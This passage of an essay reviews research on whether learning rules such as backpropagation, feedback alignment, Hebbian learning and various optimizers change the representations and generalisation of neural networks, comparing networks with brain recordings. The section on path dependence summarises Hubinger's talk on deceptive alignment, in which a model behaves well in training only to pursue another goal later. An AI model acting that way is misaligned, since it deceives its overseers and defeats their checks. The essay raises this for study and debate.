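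To connect these updates to the network's behavior, Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate an effective neural tangent kernel. This is a table of numbers *K*(*i*, *j*) stating how strongly an error on training example *j* changes the output for input *i*:

rate of change of output *i* = the sum over *j* of *K*(*i*, *j*) × Δⱼ.

In the two-weight model under gradient descent, *K* is the dot product of the two inputs. It is 5 for (1, 2) with itself and 1 for (1, 0) with (1, 2), so whenever the prediction for the training example rises by 5, the prediction for (1, 0) rises by 1. By the same reasoning, the prediction for (1, 0) rises by 1 for every 3 under sign descent and doesn't change under the sparse rule, so the two rules predict 1.67 and 0.

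In a deep network, each layer adds a term to the kernel for a pair of inputs. The term is the similarity between the layer's activities for the two inputs, multiplied by how well the true gradient for one input matches the rule's pseudo-gradient for the other. If a rule's pseudo-gradients are unrelated to the true gradients, the earlier layers contribute nothing useful.

### When hidden activity stays fixed, and when it changes

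A wide network can learn in two ways. In the lazy regime, each weight moves so little that the hidden activities barely change, but the small weight changes add up to a large change in the output. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the hidden activities adapt to the task. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 hidden units, which they trained by gradient descent at two output scales to imitate a network with three hidden units. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden units' weights grew and gathered around the directions that the three units used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

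In the lazy limit the kernel stays fixed, so it directly shows the learning rule's inductive bias. Under gradient descent, every layer contributes to the kernel. Under feedback alignment with three hidden layers and a correlation of 0.5 between feedback and forward weights, the last hidden layer contributes fully, the one below it at half strength, and the first at a quarter. The usual random feedback is unrelated to the forward weights, so the correlation is 0 and only the last hidden layer contributes. Feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule then all have the same kernel, and they learn exactly what the network would learn from training only its output weights.

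None of the rules changes the hidden activity in the lazy limit, so networks that start out identical would still have identical hidden representations after training, as measured by RSA or CKA. Yet the network trained with gradient descent would make different predictions from the others on new inputs.

The rich regime is more informative because hidden activities can change, and different learning rules change them in different ways. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on ten random inputs. The learned representations differed substantially between rules, as their theory predicted. Under feedback alignment, the network's pseudo-gradients gradually came to match its true gradients. The network's kernel was initially the least suited to the task but ended up better suited than the kernel from gradient descent.

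For a simple linear network with uncorrelated inputs, exact formulas show how strongly the final hidden activity reflects the target. Before training, this strength is 1. If *q* is the size of the target times a number that sets how rich the training is, gradient descent ends at √(1 + *q*²). Feedback alignment ends at 1 + *a*², where *a* solves ½*a*³ + (1 + ρ)*a* = *q* and ρ measures how well the feedback weights initially match the forward weights, with 0 for unrelated and 1 for perfectly matched. When *q* is 1.5, gradient descent reaches 1.80, feedback alignment with unrelated feedback reaches 2.00, and feedback alignment with initially matched feedback reaches only 1.45. Matched feedback produces less feature learning because the network can reduce its error with smaller changes to its hidden layer. When *q* is 12, gradient descent reaches 12.0, compared with 8.0 for unrelated feedback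 and 6.9 for matched feedback. Which rule produces more feature learning can therefore depend on the scale of the network's output.

The Hebbian rule is the clearest exception. Gradient descent and feedback alignment make hidden activity more similar for inputs with similar targets. In the linear network, the Hebbian rule only makes the activity for each input larger, by an amount that depends on the network's error on that input. More generally, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the hidden layers of Hebbian networks adapt mainly to the statistics of the inputs, and that most task-relevant learning happens in the last layer. Such a network can fit its training data even if its hidden layers represent little about the task.

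These calculations refute the strong claim about representations, since different rules produce different hidden activity within one mathematical framework, even when the data, objective and architecture are the same. They provide little evidence about the weak claim, because the experiments use tiny datasets and the theory takes too much computation to apply to large ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan also left open how well the different rules generalize as training becomes richer. The theory does describe real networks of a few thousand units well, and its squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to their width.

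### The case that almost any rule finds the same function

There is a serious theoretical argument that these differences matter little in practice. As with the rescaled network, different weights can compute the same function. If some functions correspond to a far larger volume of weight settings than others, a search will probably find one of them unless it is strongly biased against them. If those functions are also simple, the network is biased toward simple solutions even before training begins.

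To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that only two functions fit the training data, and that one in a million random weight settings computes the simple function while one in a trillion computes the complicated one. Someone who kept drawing random weights until they fit the data would get the simple function 999,999 times in a million. A learning rule would need an enormous bias toward the complicated function to find it regularly.

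In the two-weight model, no function has this advantage, because every setting of the weights computes a different function. If one draws the weights from a standard bell curve and keeps only those that fit the training example, the predictions for (1, 0) average 1, as under gradient descent, but typically differ from that average by about 0.9. The argument depends on deep networks favoring some functions much more strongly than this model does.

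Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD finds each function about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.85 million weights, and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times with SGD from different random weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded its answers on the same 100 test images and treated that list as the function it had learned. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 10³⁰, and a network this flexible could in principle produce any of them.

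Mingard and colleagues compared the results with the distribution from drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training images. In Bayesian terms, the share of random weights that compute a function is its prior probability, and discarding functions that don't fit the data gives the posterior. Drawing weights until they fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide random networks.

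The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability in each. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7 percent of SGD's runs. On average, SGD misclassified 1.88 percent of test images, and the random-network approximation misclassified 1.61 percent. If every function that fit the training images were equally likely, a typical network would misclassify about half the test images.

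The agreement extended to clothing photographs, film reviews and radar data, to convolutional and recurrent networks, and to Adam and three other variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the main inductive bias is present before training, in the way weights translate into functions. They also measured smaller differences between optimizers, which they call second-order effects. Their conclusion is close to the weak claim about learning rules, except that they attribute the main bias to the network's architecture. It therefore doesn't support Betker's view that the dataset determines everything.

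### Training by guesswork

A more direct test is guess-and-check training, which uses no gradients. The computer draws random weights until the network fits the training data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) discusses an experiment of this kind by Chiang and colleagues (2023), who found that random networks with a low training loss also do well on new data. So gradient descent isn't necessary for generalization, at least in networks small enough to train this way.

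*Neural Redshift* reports that the result holds under a different loss function but disappears in an architecture designed to lack the usual preference for simple functions. Standard networks also have bad solutions that fit the training data, but random sampling is unlikely to find them. These findings support the volume argument and again trace the bias to the architecture. The idea recurs in the subtitle of *Deep lifts* (2026), which states that networks can generalize "even with the dumbest optimizer".

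The method becomes impractical as the training set grows. If each guess had an even chance of labeling each image correctly, fitting 20 images would take about a million guesses, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. A bias toward simple functions improves the odds but doesn't remove the problem, so researchers can't train a modern language model by guessing to see whether it resembles the original.

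Mingard and colleagues' approximation allows larger training sets, but their evidence has other limits. They reduced every image task to two classes and used test sets of only 50 or 100 examples, because larger test sets would produce too many different functions to count. All of their optimizers follow the gradient in some form, so the agreement doesn't show what a Hebbian network would do. The agreement also concerns only the networks' outputs, not their hidden activity.

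The test images also came from the same collections as the training images. This is a little like testing the two-weight model only on multiples of (1, 2), where every rule agrees. Unfamiliar inputs, such as the letter Q given to a digit reader, matter most for values, but these tests would not show disagreements over them.

In the lazy limit of Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, feedback alignment with unrelated feedback, direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule all give the average prediction of the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used as their benchmark, but gradient descent does not. Mingard and colleagues noticed a similar gap when about a third of ordinary SGD runs produced functions that an idealized version of gradient descent, with infinite width and tiny steps, never did. Ordinary SGD was thus closer to random sampling than to its idealized version, and they could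 not fully explain why.

### Whether the path of training matters

If volume decides the outcome, the path training takes should make little difference. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called this low path dependence, where similar training processes all converge on essentially the same simple solution. Under high path dependence, what a network happens to learn early affects what it can easily learn next, so runs that fit the training data equally well may behave differently elsewhere. Hubinger was mainly concerned with a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Since such a model would look the same in training as one with the intended goal, he argued that inductive biases must decide between them.

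As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited repeated training runs of BERT, a language model, on exactly the same data. Some of the resulting models generalized similarly and others very differently. Reinforcement learning is also known for succeeding in one run and failing in the next with identical settings. For low path dependence, Hubinger cited Mingard and colleagues, as well as grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new problems for a long time and then learns an exact method. An audience member pointed out that grokking in this experiment does not happen without weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, and Hubinger agreed. The convergence may therefore depend partly on the objective as well. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both possibilities plausible.

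*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* divides path dependence into properties that can vary independently, including whether repeated runs give similar models and whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one. With high path dependence, an early check of a model's goals is more likely to stay valid, but two AI companies using slightly different procedures could end up with models that behave differently. One commenter argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and that low path dependence is harder to prove because it requires showing that two models agree on practically all inputs.

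Training can produce the same solution on every run even when that solution depends on the learning rule. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero always reaches (1, 2) and sign descent always reaches (5/3, 5/3), and these solutions give different outputs for the input (1, 0). High path dependence doesn't settle whether the rule matters either. It gives a rule more ways to affect the outcome, by changing what the network learns first, but it also adds variation between runs that could hide the rule's effect.

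### A dispute over whether data can matter more

Hubinger's talk gave a simple example of inductive bias. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and is then tested with the colors swapped. Color and shape fit the training data equally well, but the network always classifies by color. In the comments, a user called TurnTrout replied that "this is more about data" than about which solution is easier to implement. TurnTrout cited the related case of texture, where standard training shows image networks small random crops that often contain an object's texture but not its whole shape. TurnTrout wrote that networks trained on more natural crops learn to use shape, as people do. TurnTrout added that a vision system modeled on that of primates also relied on texture, so the architecture was not the cause.

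Research on texture largely supports this account. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) showed that the same architecture learns to rely on texture when trained on one set of images and on shape when trained on another. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that architecture and objective had small but significant effects. Changing how images were altered during training, such as by cropping them less aggressively, had a much larger effect. Networks that classified by texture still held more information about shape in their later layers than their answers reflected, so their preference for texture came partly from how they used their representations.

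Hubinger answered that TurnTrout's claim "seems confused". In Hubinger's view, data and inductive biases are both essential, and it isn't meaningful to say that one matters more. Anyone who fixes only one "can learn essentially any algorithm" by varying the other. Hubinger also denied that the relevant biases had to be unique to artificial networks, arguing that people and AI systems may share most of their inductive biases because anything that generalizes well needs a preference for simplicity. But that preference doesn't by itself produce the values people want an AI system to have.

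The reply is right about Betker's "nothing else", because the example (1, 2) with target 5 does not determine a prediction for (1, 0) until something besides the data selects one solution. But this inductive bias need not come from the learning rule. If it came entirely from architecture and initialization, data alone would still be insufficient, and the learning rule would make no difference. Refuting the strong claim about learning rules requires cases where only the rule changes, such as the two-weight model and Bordelon and Pehlevan's networks.

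The weak claim still holds despite the reply, because two things can both be essential while one accounts for more of the observed differences. A field's area depends on both its length and its width, but if all the fields in a district are about 10 meters wide and 10 to 100 meters long, most of the variation in area comes from length. Data and learning rules can be compared in the same way, provided one specifies which datasets and which rules are being compared.

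Whether the data or the learning rule matters more can depend on how widely each is varied. Under gradient descent, raising the training target in the two-weight model from 5 to 6 changes the prediction for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.2, and raising it to 10 changes the prediction to 2. Keeping the target at 5 but replacing gradient descent with sign descent changes the prediction to 1.67, a larger effect than the first change of data but smaller than the second. Hubinger's point that one can learn almost anything by varying the bias applies when any rule is allowed, whereas defenders of the weak claim usually have in mind the handful of optimizers that AI companies use. A comparison with people needs a range of rules wide enough to include whatever rule the brain follows.

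## Experiments that replace backpropagation with biologically plausible rules

Biologically plausible rules vary much more than SGD and Adam do, but they are useful for this comparison only if they can train a working network. Feedback alignment can train small networks but fails on deep ones. A network that barely recognizes objects will probably have representations unlike those in the visual cortex whatever rule trained it, so a fair test needs rules that differ from backpropagation but reach about the same accuracy.

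### Rules that match backpropagation on ImageNet

Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020), in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, found several such rules. They gave each network a second set of weights, *B*, to carry errors backward. Each training step updates both *B* and the forward weights, *W*. The forward weights change according to the errors that arrive through *B*, and the backward weights change to lower a separate penalty, which each layer computes without the labels. The choice of penalty defines the learning rule. With no penalty, the backward weights keep their random starting values, and the rule is feedback alignment.

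A rule called symmetric alignment uses a penalty that, in its simplest form, is ½‖*W* − *B*ᵀ‖², which pulls each backward weight in *B* toward its forward counterpart in *W*. In the digit reader, one hidden unit had weights of 0.5 to "3" and −0.25 to "8", and output errors of +0.8 and −0.8 gave it an exact error of 0.6. If its backward weights start at 0.3 and 0.1, the error that reaches it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.16. Once the penalty has moved them halfway to the forward weights, to 0.4 and −0.075, the same output errors give 0.38.

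Activation alignment compares the signals that the forward and backward weights produce from the same activity, rather than the weights themselves. Both rules are non-local because they need information that a single synapse lacks. Kunin and colleagues suggest, however, that a neuron could estimate this information by tracking how changes in its own activity affect the next neuron. Their best local rule, information alignment, uses a Hebbian term to strengthen backward weights and two other terms to keep them from growing without limit.

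The tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Backpropagation classified 70.06 percent of new photographs correctly, activation alignment 69.98 percent, symmetric alignment 69.84 percent and information alignment 67.93 percent. The two non-local rules also came close to backpropagation in a 152-layer network, scoring 78.98 and 79.15 percent against 79.31 percent. Local rules were much harder to tune. Weight mirror, an earlier local rule, reached only 64.07 percent after a search through 824 settings, compared with the 69.73 percent originally reported for it.

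Kunin and colleagues then compared the trained networks with recordings from two macaques that had seen 5,120 images of objects on random backgrounds. The recordings covered 256 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, and in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage. For each network, the researchers fitted a linear map from 25 summary components of its activity to the response at each site, and tested the predictions on the quarter of the images they had left out. Networks trained with the other rules predicted responses in both areas about as well as those trained with backpropagation, except for networks trained with plain feedback alignment, which were also very inaccurate at the task. The researchers inferred that the responses of a fully trained visual system may be nearly independent of the rule that produced them, in which case recordings from adult animals can't reveal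 how the brain learns.

This experiment makes the right comparison because it changes the learning rule while keeping the data, objective and forward architecture the same. But the successful rules are similar to backpropagation. Symmetric and activation alignment both drive the backward weights toward the forward ones, and once the two match, the update is the exact gradient. It is therefore unsurprising that these rules produce similar representations. Only the networks trained with feedback alignment, which never adjusts its backward weights, predicted the neurons worse, and their low accuracy alone could explain that. Networks with different representations can also predict neurons equally well through a fitted linear map.

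### Four rules on one small network

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared less closely related rules by training a network with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). The network was much smaller, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it learned to sort 8,000 tiny photographs into ten categories. An untrained version served as a control. Leutenegger then used RSA to compare each version with the scans of the three people in the THINGS collection.

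| Condition | Test accuracy | V1 | Object-selective cortex | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Each person against the other two | | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

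In object-selective cortex, an area that responds more to objects than to scrambled shapes, networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP all scored above the untrained network, while feedback alignment was borderline. The trained networks did not differ significantly from one another, even though their accuracies ranged from 39 to 75 percent. In IT, there were no significant differences between any of the networks, including the untrained one.

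These data are too noisy for the absence of a difference to be strong evidence that the rules are equivalent. Agreement among the three people's responses was only 0.018 in object-selective cortex, and one of the three had weak signals throughout. Two of them had seen the pictures in the same order, which inflated the agreement, and leaving out pairs of pictures from the same scanner run lowered it from 0.034 to that level. The 95 percent interval for the gap between backpropagation and feedback alignment ran from −0.001 to 0.010. Training with backpropagation improved the score by 0.011 over no training, so the data are compatible with a gap between the two rules nearly as large as the whole benefit of learning.

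The comparison also did not fully separate the learning rules. STDP and predictive coding trained only the convolutional layers, and backpropagation trained the two fully connected layers on top. STDP's 57.4 percent therefore measures how well a readout trained with backpropagation can use features learned by STDP. The IT scores come from the first of those fully connected layers, so for three of the four rules they measure a layer that backpropagation trained, though on different inputs. STDP differed in its objective too, because the timing of spikes carries no information about the labels. Feedback alignment and STDP also started from weights about 2.4 times as large as those used with the other two rules.

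The paper's title refers to V1, where the untrained network scored highest. Leutenegger has since added a note withdrawing the claim that this result is robust, because it depends on choices such as the normalization identified in the November 2026 analysis. The untrained network's lead also disappears when the pictures are shrunk to the 32-pixel size used in training. In object-selective cortex, the network trained with backpropagation still scored higher than the untrained one when units were standardized, but Leutenegger did not retest how the trained rules compared with each other there.

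The trained rules did differ in V1, but their order depends on the measure. Under RSA, STDP scored slightly above backpropagation. Under the later ridge regression, STDP, predictive coding and feedback alignment all scored clearly below backpropagation. An earlier correction to the evaluation had lowered predictive coding's V1 score from 0.039 to 0.012, a larger change than the gap between any two trained rules in the table. The rules therefore probably produce different representations in a network's early layers, but this experiment can't show which rule's representations are more like the brain's.

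### Studies in which another rule scored higher

Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, compared backpropagation with many alternatives and reported that predictive coding produced activity patterns most similar to the brain's. They used the Haxby dataset, which contains brain scans of people looking at pictures from several categories. They averaged each network's activity within each category, computed the dissimilarities between categories, and compared these with the dissimilarities in the scans. Only four of the alternatives learned the task.

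| Method | Fully connected network: accuracy | Similarity | Convolutional network: accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 67.16% | 0.799 | 79.10% | 0.795 |
| Feedback alignment | 58.03% | 0.796 | 63.55% | 0.793 |
| Predictive coding | 57.86% | 0.805 | 64.70% | 0.806 |
| Local losses | 64.08% | 0.794 | 69.85% | 0.798 |
| Forward-forward | 55.22% | 0.813 | Failed to learn | |

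The learning rules did not reach equal accuracy. In the convolutional network, predictive coding's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than backpropagation's, while its similarity score was 0.011 higher. Lv and colleagues give no error bars for the similarity scores, so the 0.011 difference could be due to chance.

Their scores look high partly because they were measured with cosine similarity, which compares two lists without first subtracting their averages. Dissimilarities are never negative, and two lists of positive numbers usually have a fairly high cosine. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), for example, have a correlation of −1 but a cosine of 0.71. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the 0.8 comes from the measure.

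Lv and colleagues speculate that predictive coding would resemble the brain even more if it became as accurate as backpropagation. Their results give this little support, since forward-forward had the lowest accuracy of any method and the highest similarity to the brain. Forward-forward also changes the objective, because it trains each layer separately to tell real examples from false ones. So does the local-losses method, which trains each layer with its own classifier. Only feedback alignment and predictive coding isolate the learning rule even approximately, and in both networks one scored above backpropagation and the other below it.

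*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison. Ordinary direct feedback alignment uses fixed random feedback matrices, regardless of how the layers above respond to the current input. Lin and colleagues replace each matrix with a small two-layer network that learns to predict the right answer from the corresponding hidden layer's activity. The slopes of this network determine how much of the output error each hidden unit receives, so the feedback depends on the input and improves during training.

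With this change, a 32-layer convolutional network reached 61.28 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 44.20 percent for direct feedback alignment and 69.22 percent for backpropagation. However, those networks had three blocks and still used ordinary backpropagation inside each one.

To compare the networks with brains, Lin and colleagues used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to judge either motion or color, depending on a cue. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, on the same kind of task. Some networks learned with the new rule and others with backpropagation through time, which passes errors backward through earlier moments as well as through layers. They measured accuracy and the Procrustes distance to the recordings at many points during training and plotted one against the other, which allows a comparison at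 equal accuracy even if one rule learns faster. Both kinds of network moved closer to the recordings as they got better at the task, and at high accuracy the networks trained with the new rule were consistently closer.

If this result holds up, some differences between rules remain even when accuracy is matched. But it rests on three runs per rule and a single set of recordings, and a smaller distance to one group of neurons could reflect something incidental, such as how much of a network's activity encodes its easiest features. The new rule is also fairly close to backpropagation. Its helper networks follow the gradient of the same loss, and the errors they deliver point closer to the right direction than those of direct feedback alignment.

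### Telling rules apart while a network learns

Kunin and colleagues could not identify the learning rule from a finished network's predictions of neural responses. Several of the same researchers then asked whether they could learn more by observing networks during training. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four rules: SGD with momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), Adam, feedback alignment or information alignment. They varied the architecture, task, batch size and random starting weights. The tasks included recognizing spoken words and learning from photographs without labels.

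At regular intervals during training, they recorded simple statistics of each layer, such as the average weight or the overall size of the activity. They then trained a classifier to identify the learning rule from these statistics. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The best classifier, which combined many decision trees, rarely confused the rules, and it did almost as well on architectures that were not used to train it. It easily distinguished SGD with momentum from information alignment, although the two reach similar accuracy on ImageNet. Information alignment is also one of the rules that predicted monkey neurons about as well as backpropagation.

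These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The most informative statistics for the activity data described its overall size, which does not affect RSA, CKA or fitted linear maps. A learning rule can therefore change a network in an easily detectable way that the usual similarity scores do not reflect. As with the rescaled network, such a change need not affect behavior.

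A simpler, linear classifier had more trouble identifying the rules when each record was averaged over all of training. Measurements spread widely over training worked better than the same number taken close together, and a classifier trained on data from one third of the training period did worse on the other two thirds. Nayebi and colleagues also simulated the limits of real experiments by adding noise and hiding most of the units. In a test that separated feedback alignment from information alignment, measurements of activity were the most robust, and a few hundred units could be enough. Measurements of the weights became unreliable with fairly small amounts of noise. The researchers concluded that repeated recordings from several hundred neurons over the course of learning might reveal an animal's learning rule.

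A classifier of this kind has to be trained on examples where the learning rule is already known, and no such examples exist for brains. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) avoided this problem by deriving how each rule should change neural activity. In a brain-machine interface, a decoder translates the activity of an animal's recorded neurons into cursor movement. The experimenter chooses the decoder, so they know exactly how each recorded neuron affects the cursor, and they can make the animal learn again by changing the decoder.

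Suppose the new decoder gives neuron A a weight of 1 and neuron B a weight of 0. A brain that learns from the cursor's error needs an internal estimate of how each neuron affects the cursor. It can't know the new weights at once, so its estimate might be 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. When the cursor is too far left, this brain raises A by 0.6 for every 0.8 it raises B, although B no longer moves the cursor. The cursor still moves toward the target because A is rising, but by the time A has risen by the 1 unit needed to reach it, B has risen by 1.33.

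A brain that learns from reward needs no such estimate. Its neurons fluctuate at random, and it reinforces fluctuations that precede a better result. Higher activity in A brings more reward and higher activity in B makes no difference, so on average only A changes. Portes and colleagues defined the reward as minus the squared distance from the target, so both methods improve the same quantity and differ only in the update. Both bring the cursor to the target, but B becomes active when the brain learns from the estimate and stays unchanged when it learns from reward. The task doesn't constrain B's activity, so the learning rule determines it, as in the two-weight model.

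Portes and colleagues tested the idea in simulated recurrent networks. They trained a network to move a cursor to four targets, switched the decoder, and trained identical copies with each learning rule. Experimenters can't see the connections between an animal's neurons, so the researchers estimated how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, before and after learning, and compared the change with each rule's prediction. This identified the right rule when the network's internal estimate of the decoder was clearly different from the actual decoder. It stopped working once the estimate became accurate, so only the early part of learning can be studied this way. It also failed for reward learning when strong sensory feedback dominated the activity, and for error-based learning when the neurons' random fluctuations were confined to very few patterns. The researchers did not apply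 the method to animal recordings. Doing so would probably require recording many neurons over long periods, and the recordings could mix several kinds of learning.

### Looking for backpropagated errors in the brain

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) used brain data to investigate the brain's learning rule more directly. If the brain sends errors back through the visual system much as backpropagation does, activity should first spread from early areas to late ones, and errors should then travel from late areas to early ones. Their main model was DINOv3, a vision network that learns without labels by training one copy of itself to match the output of another, slowly changing copy. For each picture, they extracted the activity in each layer and the gradients that backpropagation would send back through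 it. They then used ridge regression to predict brain responses separately from the activity and the gradients.

The ordinary activity followed the expected order. In functional MRI scans of eight people, regions farther from V1 tended to match deeper layers, with a correlation of 0.35. In magnetoencephalography recordings from four people, which track the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment, shallow layers gave their best predictions earlier than deep layers did.

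The gradients also predicted brain responses, and they explained some activity that the forward pass did not, mostly in late visual areas and from half a second after a picture appeared. But their order did not fit backpropagation. Regions farther from V1 tended to match the gradients of shallower layers, with a correlation of −0.27. The gradients of all layers predicted brain activity best at the same moment, about when the last forward layer did, instead of in sequence from deep to shallow. Seven other vision models also had gradients that predicted brain activity, and the same ordering patterns appeared when Raugel and colleagues combined all eight models. They concluded that brains and deep networks may share similar content while relying on fundamentally different mechanisms to learn it.

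That conclusion would support the skeptical view about representations, because at least some of the resemblance would then persist under a different learning rule. But the evidence for a different mechanism is suggestive at best. The gradients come from DINOv3's objective, and a brain that used backpropagation with another objective would have different error signals. Adults may also not learn much from looking at photographs. The timing test assumes that a backward sweep follows the forward one, but the cortical circuit that Max and colleagues simulated approximates backpropagation continuously, without separate phases, so simultaneous peaks are weaker evidence against a circuit of that kind. The reversed spatial order is harder to reconcile with backpropagation, though both correlations are modest. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that the brain's mechanism may share some features with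 backpropagation, as predictive coding does.

### Equal similarity at equal accuracy

When two rules produce equally accurate networks that predict the same neurons equally well, the task, data and architecture probably determined most of what the measure can detect. ImageNet has enough photographs and categories to constrain a network tightly, and the features that help to recognize objects may be much the same however a network finds them. This favors the weak claim about representations. It doesn't support the strong claim, because Nayebi and colleagues' classifier could still distinguish networks trained with different rules, and in the theory of wide networks, different rules produce different hidden activity even when the data are the same.

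It also does not establish the weak claim, because Kunin and colleagues varied only the learning rule in their comparison with monkeys. To show that the rule's effect is relatively small, they would also have had to train networks on different photographs or for a different task, and score those networks against the same neurons.

Another problem is that requiring equal accuracy excludes the rules that differ most from backpropagation. On ten categories of tiny photographs, Lv and colleagues' convolutional networks reached 73.64 percent accuracy with backpropagation, 59.60 with feedback alignment, 33.19 with STDP and 29.86 with Hebbian learning. On a hundred categories, the STDP and Hebbian networks failed to learn at all. The rules that pass the accuracy test tend to make updates close to the gradient, so the finding that successful rules give similar networks could largely be a finding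 about gradient descent. The brain might learn well in some other way. If it does, none of the artificial networks in these studies learns as the brain does, and the similarity among them is weak evidence about how far the brain's representations could differ from theirs.

These networks also had no values to measure. They classified pictures, moved cursors or made simple decisions, and the experimenters scored each output as right or wrong. The closest to a language model was a small transformer that Lin and colleagues trained on WikiText-2 text. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. Backpropagation reached 84.02, nonlinear direct feedback alignment 87.96 and the older version of direct feedback alignment 229.64. A model that uncertain about the next word can't express stable preferences about anything. Testing the claim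 about values would require a language model trained with one of these rules and capable enough to make consistent choices, and none of these studies trained one.

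## Experiments that change the optimizer, the random seed or the search process

Researchers have trained many capable language models with different optimizers, but none yet with a biologically plausible rule. SGD, Adam, Shampoo and the newer Muon all rely on backpropagation, so they cover a narrow range of learning rules. The choice of rule matters if even these optimizers produce different networks.

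### Optimizers that account for how weights interact

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. If the loss is bowl-shaped, an optimizer can affect only how fast training reaches the single lowest point. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and optimizers that take different paths may end at different ones.

Their main example concerns the preconditioner, a matrix that an optimizer multiplies the gradient by before taking a step. Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it treats each weight separately, while Shampoo's is non-diagonal and also reflects how changing one weight alters the gradient for another.

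Suppose a network's output is *w*₁ + *w*₂, both weights are 0, and the target is 1. Raising just one weight by 1 would remove the error. An optimizer that treats the weights separately and takes a full step raises both by 1, so the output overshoots to 2. An optimizer that accounts for their interaction raises each by 0.5, which brings the output to 1. Pascanu and colleagues expect repeated overshooting and correction to spread what a network learns over more of its capacity than necessary. Later training would then be more likely to damage what the network had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

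One experiment compared three optimizers, SGD, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay step) and Shampoo, on MNIST, a collection of scanned digits. A network with one hidden layer learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. For each of ten random seeds, all three optimizers started from identical weights. Shampoo's networks did best on average across the three versions, mainly because they forgot less of what they had learned. With 100 hidden units, Shampoo also produced hidden activity that occupied fewer dimensions.

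In another test, a network trained on only the digits 0 and 1, then only 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Adam also made the hidden activity for different digits more alike. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not reduce the forgetting, even though smaller steps would prevent the overshoot in the two-weight example, so it is unclear whether overshooting causes the forgetting.

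The shuffled-pixel test is a clean comparison because the data, objective, architecture and initial weights are the same, and its result is evidence against the strong claim about representations. But the networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer that produces sparse networks. It scales each weight's step by a power of the weight's size, so weights near zero barely move unless the loss can't fall any other way. An earlier method achieved the same effect by rewriting the model's weights as powers of other numbers. They acknowledge the objection that, given this equivalence, changing the architecture might achieve whatever changing the optimizer does. They reply that someone fine-tuning a finished model can still choose the optimizer but usually not the architecture.

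### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a more striking difference between networks with the same output. Their networks take a pixel's position and return its color, so running a network on every position produces a picture of its complete output. Each hidden unit's activity also forms a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds that output.

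On the website Picbreeder, people bred images by picking the ones they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by varying the networks that generated those images, sometimes adding units and connections. Nobody set a target image, and one line of descent led to a network that generated a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted that network into a standard layered one, replaced its weights with random values, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, until its image looked the same as the original.

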